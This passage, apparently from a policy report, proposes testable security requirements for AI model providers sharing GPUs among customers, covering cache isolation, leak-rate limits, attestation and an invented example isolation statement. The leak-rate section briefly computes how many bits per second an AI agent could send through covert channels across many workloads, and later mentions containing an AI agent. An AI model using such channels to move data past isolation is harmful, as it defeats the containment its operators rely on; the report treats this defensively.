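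The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests a temporary solution in which operators start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where accelerator fabrics and management networks need additional controls. NIST's outline assumes the less demanding moderate baseline.

### Nine candidate requirements

Each requirement in the table is worded so that an assessor could check it. Requirements marked "Inferred" follow from the evidence in earlier sections, but the named sources haven't proposed them in this form.

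| Requirement | Possible wording | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | List every kind of component that two customers may share | Inferred; ETSI requires an internal inventory |
| Cache scope | No customer can detect another's private text in the cache | Proposed by Sun and Xiao |
| Adapters, logs and telemetry | A customer's credentials reach only that customer's data | Inferred; NIST proposes narrow permissions for each service |
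| Leak-rate limits | Publish the highest known leak rate and keep the total below a stated limit | Inferred; the 1985 Orange Book is a precedent |
| Clearing on handover | Clear every component that held customer data before reassigning it | Proposed by NVIDIA |
| Patch deadlines | Fix or contain a published cross-tenant flaw within a set time | Proposed for cloud services by FedRAMP; inferred for accelerators |
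| Attested configuration | Give customers signed evidence of firmware, software and isolation settings | Proposed by OpenAI and NVIDIA for firmware and software; inferred for settings |
| Retest triggers | Repeat the relevant tests after a major change or a new attack | Proposed by ETSI for major updates; inferred for new attacks |
| Right to test and see results | Let customers test with two accounts and read the findings | Proposed in part by PCI DSS and ETSI |

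### A declaration of what is shared

Customers can't ask about a boundary they don't know exists. The startup in the previous section could supply three genuine certificates, none of which covered the GPUs. ETSI requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, but not to show it to customers.

To test a declaration, the assessor sends a request and has the provider trace every process, cache, disk and log the request reaches. The provider fails the test if the declaration omits any shared component, even a well-protected one.

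Providers may object that such a list helps attackers and would quickly become outdated because schedulers constantly move work around. The declaration can avoid most of both problems by naming kinds of components instead of addresses and describing the most sharing the scheduler allows. Some of the information will still help attackers, but customers need it because they can't judge any of the other evidence without knowing whether they share a GPU.

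### Cache scope

Sun and Xiao recommend separate cache salts, which would stop the cache sharing between unrelated customers that Gu and colleagues detected. The assessor can check for this sharing with the four-request test described earlier, but should repeat the test on every route through which customers buy access.

Resellers make it harder to assign responsibility, because the model provider may not know who the resellers' customers are. The standard should therefore make the company that sells to the customer responsible for the whole route the customer's requests take, including the contracts and credentials needed to keep that customer's cache separate.

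The main objection to isolation is that it raises the cost of serving AI agents, but a provider can avoid most of the extra cost by sharing only the agents' public instructions. A standard could allow this exception if the provider publishes the exact text it shares and isolates everything else by default.

### Adapters, logs and telemetry

NIST's outline suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own identities, and restricting service accounts to specific data, models and computing resources. Doing this separately for each tenant would have prevented the monitoring failure in which one key could read every tenant's records. The marker tests described earlier would check whether the separation works.

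ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions for security investigations, but it doesn't require them to keep customers' logs separate. More logging helps investigators after an incident but also creates more copies of prompts that could leak.

Operators have good reason to want some data from all tenants together, since a failing switch or an abusive customer may be visible only in data from the whole cluster. The standard can let staff see this data while denying it to any credential that a customer's software uses. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* has a useful rule for staff accounts, which requires suppliers to log every privileged action and link it to a named person.

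### Leak-rate limits

Neither ETSI's standard nor NIST's outline sets a numerical limit on leaks. A new standard could require the provider to run the best published covert-channel tests on a reserved machine and publish the channel capacities it measures.

A limit on each channel isn't enough, because a sender can use several at once. If there are *n* pairs of cooperating workloads and each pair has *m* channels that don't interfere, the total capacity is

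$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_{ij} .$$

The limit should apply to everything one tenant can send, although this is much harder to measure than a single channel, because a tenant can use many channels at once. If the limit were 1 bit per second per channel, an AI agent with 50 workloads, each paired with a receiver across two channels, could send up to 100 bits per second. The 1985 guidelines classed anything above that rate as high.

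The requirements should also depend on what customers can do. Customers who can only send prompts can't run the programs used in most hardware tests, so cache and queue timings matter more in their case. The hardware limit is needed for customers who run their own code or agents.

Any limit on leakage rates chosen today would be partly arbitrary. Better attacks may raise the known rates, and an operator can't redesign a chip that exceeds the limit. NVIDIA also considers some measured leaks too coarse to be a security issue. A first edition of the standard could instead require providers to disclose the known rates and offer separate hardware to customers who find them too high. A later edition could set a limit once several laboratories have repeated the measurements.

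### Clearing on handover

For a model server, the standard should extend NVIDIA's rule on wiping machines between tenants to unloaded adapters, deleted cache entries and private weights that the server has copied to a local disk. ETSI's disposal rule applies when an organisation decommissions a system or transfers a model or its training data, so an operator could comply without clearing a GPU between two customers.

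The marker tests and sampling described earlier can check this. The burden on the operator depends on how often servers change customers. If clearing a server takes 30 minutes, it takes up about 6% of the server's time when customers rent for eight hours, but less than 0.1% when they rent for 30 days. Operators who sell short rentals have the most to gain from skipping the work and the most handovers at which data could leak.

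### Patch deadlines

ETSI requires developers to provide security patches "where possible" and operators to pass them on, but sets no deadline. Under that wording, nobody would have had to install the fix for the NVIDIA container flaw. FedRAMP's target of partial mitigation within two or four days is a better starting point.

The deadline should apply to reducing the risk rather than to patching, because some flaws have no patch. An operator could comply by separating tenants or turning off a feature while it waits for the vendor. The assessor can compare the date of each relevant advisory with the operator's records, then run a harmless test like the one that revealed the container flaw.

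A hurried update may crash a service or introduce another fault, and a training job may have to stop while the update is installed. These are weaker reasons to delay an update in model serving, where an operator with several copies of a model can usually update one while the others answer requests. An operator with only one copy would need planned downtime or a spare server.

### Attested configuration

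In 2024, OpenAI proposed that GPUs should be able to prove their identity and integrity, and that only authorised GPUs should be able to decrypt model weights. It also suggested encrypting a user's data all the way to the GPUs that process the request, though this wouldn't separate prompts in the same batch.

NVIDIA recommends attestation for host processors, DPUs and management controllers. In its design, a service in the operator's control plane checks the signed reports. A customer would therefore have to trust the operator's result unless she or an independent party could verify the reports.

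A standard should also cover settings that can be wrong even when the software is approved, such as cache salts, the IOMMU and error-correcting memory. The assessor can change one of these on a reserved server and check that the report changes and the key server withholds the customer's key. Current hardware reports often don't include these settings, so providers would need to add their own signed records.

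Even complete records would leave some attacks possible. The SL5 Task Force warns that current systems don't stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. Frequent software releases also require frequent changes to the list of approved hashes, which a provider may be tempted to approve without review.

### Retest triggers

ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. NIST's outline calls for vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. Neither provision lists the publication of a new attack, such as GPUThor, as a trigger for retesting.

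An assessor can check this by picking several attacks from the past year and asking what the provider did about each. The provider should have a dated record of a test or a reason why the attack doesn't apply. Small teams may struggle to keep up with the number of papers published. Clear assumptions in the isolation statement would help, because staff could look only for papers that contradict an assumption.

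Automation may reduce the work further. OpenAI is investing in AI models that continuously test its boundaries with simulated attacks. It hasn't published detection rates, so for now these tests should supplement independent assessments.

### The right to test and to see results

ETSI requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities and recommends independent testers, but it gives customers no right to test. PCI DSS lets a provider show customers evidence instead of letting them test. A standard for model serving could go further by letting a customer test isolation using two of its own accounts, under rules like Microsoft's, and read a summary of other tests.

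The assessor can check whether the right to test works in practice by applying for a test as an ordinary customer and recording how long approval takes. Providers reasonably worry that a careless tester could crash a shared server or that a thief could claim to be testing. Reserved hardware would make most of the riskier tests safe, but the provider would have to set it up like the servers customers use.

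### An example isolation statement

Alder is an invented company that sells access to a language model by the token. It rents servers from Lowmoor, an invented neocloud. Its one-page statement might look like this:

| Part | Alder's isolation statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | A customer using its own key cannot read another customer's prompts, answers, adapter or logs, or detect whether another customer has sent a particular private text. The claim excludes attacks by Alder, Lowmoor or anyone with physical access. |
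| Scope | Alder's chat service, model-server release 7, on H100 servers at two Lowmoor sites. It excludes batch jobs and customers of resellers. |
| Shared components | Alder's customers share the model server, its batches, GPUs, host memory and log database. Each has a separate cache salt, adapter and log credential. Alder shares Lowmoor's fabric with other companies. |
| Evidence | An outside firm, which Alder chose and paid, ran 200 four-request cache tests. It found no sharing, but 12 tests were inconclusive. In ten days of marker tests, it found an error message that revealed an adapter's name. Alder fixed this and the firm confirmed the fix. GPUs and host processors sign reports of their firmware. |
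| Not tested | Lowmoor's network settings, its DPUs and its clearing of returned servers. Alder relies on Lowmoor's SOC 2 report for these. |
| Date | Tests ended on 2 October 2026. The statement expires on 2 April 2027, or earlier if Alder changes how the cache works or someone publishes an attack that defeats separate salts. |
| Known leaks | Response times reveal how busy the server is. Other customers' traffic can slightly change an answer, because batch invariance is off. People who share one account can detect each other's cached text. |

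The 188 conclusive cache tests don't establish that sharing never happens. If the tests were independent and would have detected any sharing, they exclude, with 95% confidence, a rate above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/188} \approx 1.6\% .$$

A hospital that sends prompts directly to Alder could reasonably rely on the cache result for many purposes. It should ask more about Lowmoor, because the SOC 2 report may not cover the DPUs or disk wiping. A customer that buys through a reseller can see that the statement doesn't apply to it. If Alder had only written "strict tenant isolation", neither customer would know what to ask.

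### Dedicated hardware or certified sharing

NVIDIA recommends giving each tenant a whole server where possible. This removes many of the leaks described earlier, along with others that researchers haven't discovered yet. A certificate for shared hardware can cover only the leaks that someone thought to test for. For a government's most sensitive model, the purpose-built sites in RAND's proposal are easier to defend than a partitioned public cloud.

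Dedicated hardware is a poor fit for most customers who buy tokens. Suppose a model needs eight GPUs that each cost $3 an hour. Running them continuously costs about $17,500 a month, and a customer who uses 2% of their capacity pays 50 times the cost of what it uses. The provider would still have to test anything the dedicated servers share with other customers, such as the fabric.

A standard should allow both separate and shared hardware and apply the same reporting rules to each. The case for separate hardware is strongest when customers can run their own code, when the secret being protected is small and valuable, or when the operator is trying to contain an AI agent. For a company summarising ordinary business documents, well-tested shared servers with separate caches may be enough.

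### Fixed rules or measured outcomes

A rule such as "turn on error-correcting memory" is easy to check and hard to misunderstand. But it can become outdated, and a provider may follow it and still leave another route open, as in the vCluster case.

Requirements based on measured outcomes avoid this problem but are harder to write. ETSI requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but doesn't define how strong the attacks are or how much damage is acceptable. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformity, but it would need to set a common threshold for two assessors to reach the same verdict. OpenAI's rule about a single compromised workload is better because it specifies where the attack starts and which result is forbidden.

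The standard could make outcomes mandatory and put settings in an appendix that its publisher updates more often than the main text. Despite FedRAMP's objection to minimums, the main text should keep some fixed values, especially deadlines and test intervals, because a provider that does only the minimum is still safer than one that never runs the test.

### Public or confidential reports

Confidential reports can contain network diagrams, failed tests and details of unfixed flaws. Providers also speak more openly to an auditor when their competitors won't read the answers. OpenAI shares its SOC 2 report only with authenticated users of its trust portal, which is normal for this kind of report.

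A buyer comparing ten services may have to sign up with all of them to read their audit reports, and independent researchers may never get access. Long reporting periods also delay news of failures. OpenAI has moved from six-month to twelve-month audit periods, which it describes as more comprehensive. If a control failed in July 2026, the next annual report might not disclose it until the second half of 2027.

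A public one-page statement backed by a confidential technical report would satisfy most needs on both sides. Disclosure is hardest for flaws that have no fix. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about security threats that the developers can't resolve, and operators to tell users, but on a shared model server one of those users may be the attacker. A short delay in disclosure is reasonable while the provider moves customers to safer hardware, but the standard should limit it, because customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about.

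### The cost to small providers

Suppose two independent tests a year cost $100,000 in total. That is 5% of revenue for a provider that earns $2 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. Strict rules could therefore push small companies out of the market and leave customers with fewer choices.

ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. That is sensible when the operator bears the loss, but on a shared server much of the loss falls on customers, who may tolerate less risk than an operator that saves money on testing. An exemption for small providers would have the same problem unless they had to disclose the exemption.

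Sharing test results would be a better way to reduce the cost. A GPU's hardware leaks depend mostly on its model, driver and settings, so a manufacturer or public laboratory could measure them once for many providers. Cache tests need only two accounts and a few dollars' worth of requests. Small providers would still have to pay for tests of their own networks, permissions and handovers, because another company's results can't reveal a wrong setting on their machines.
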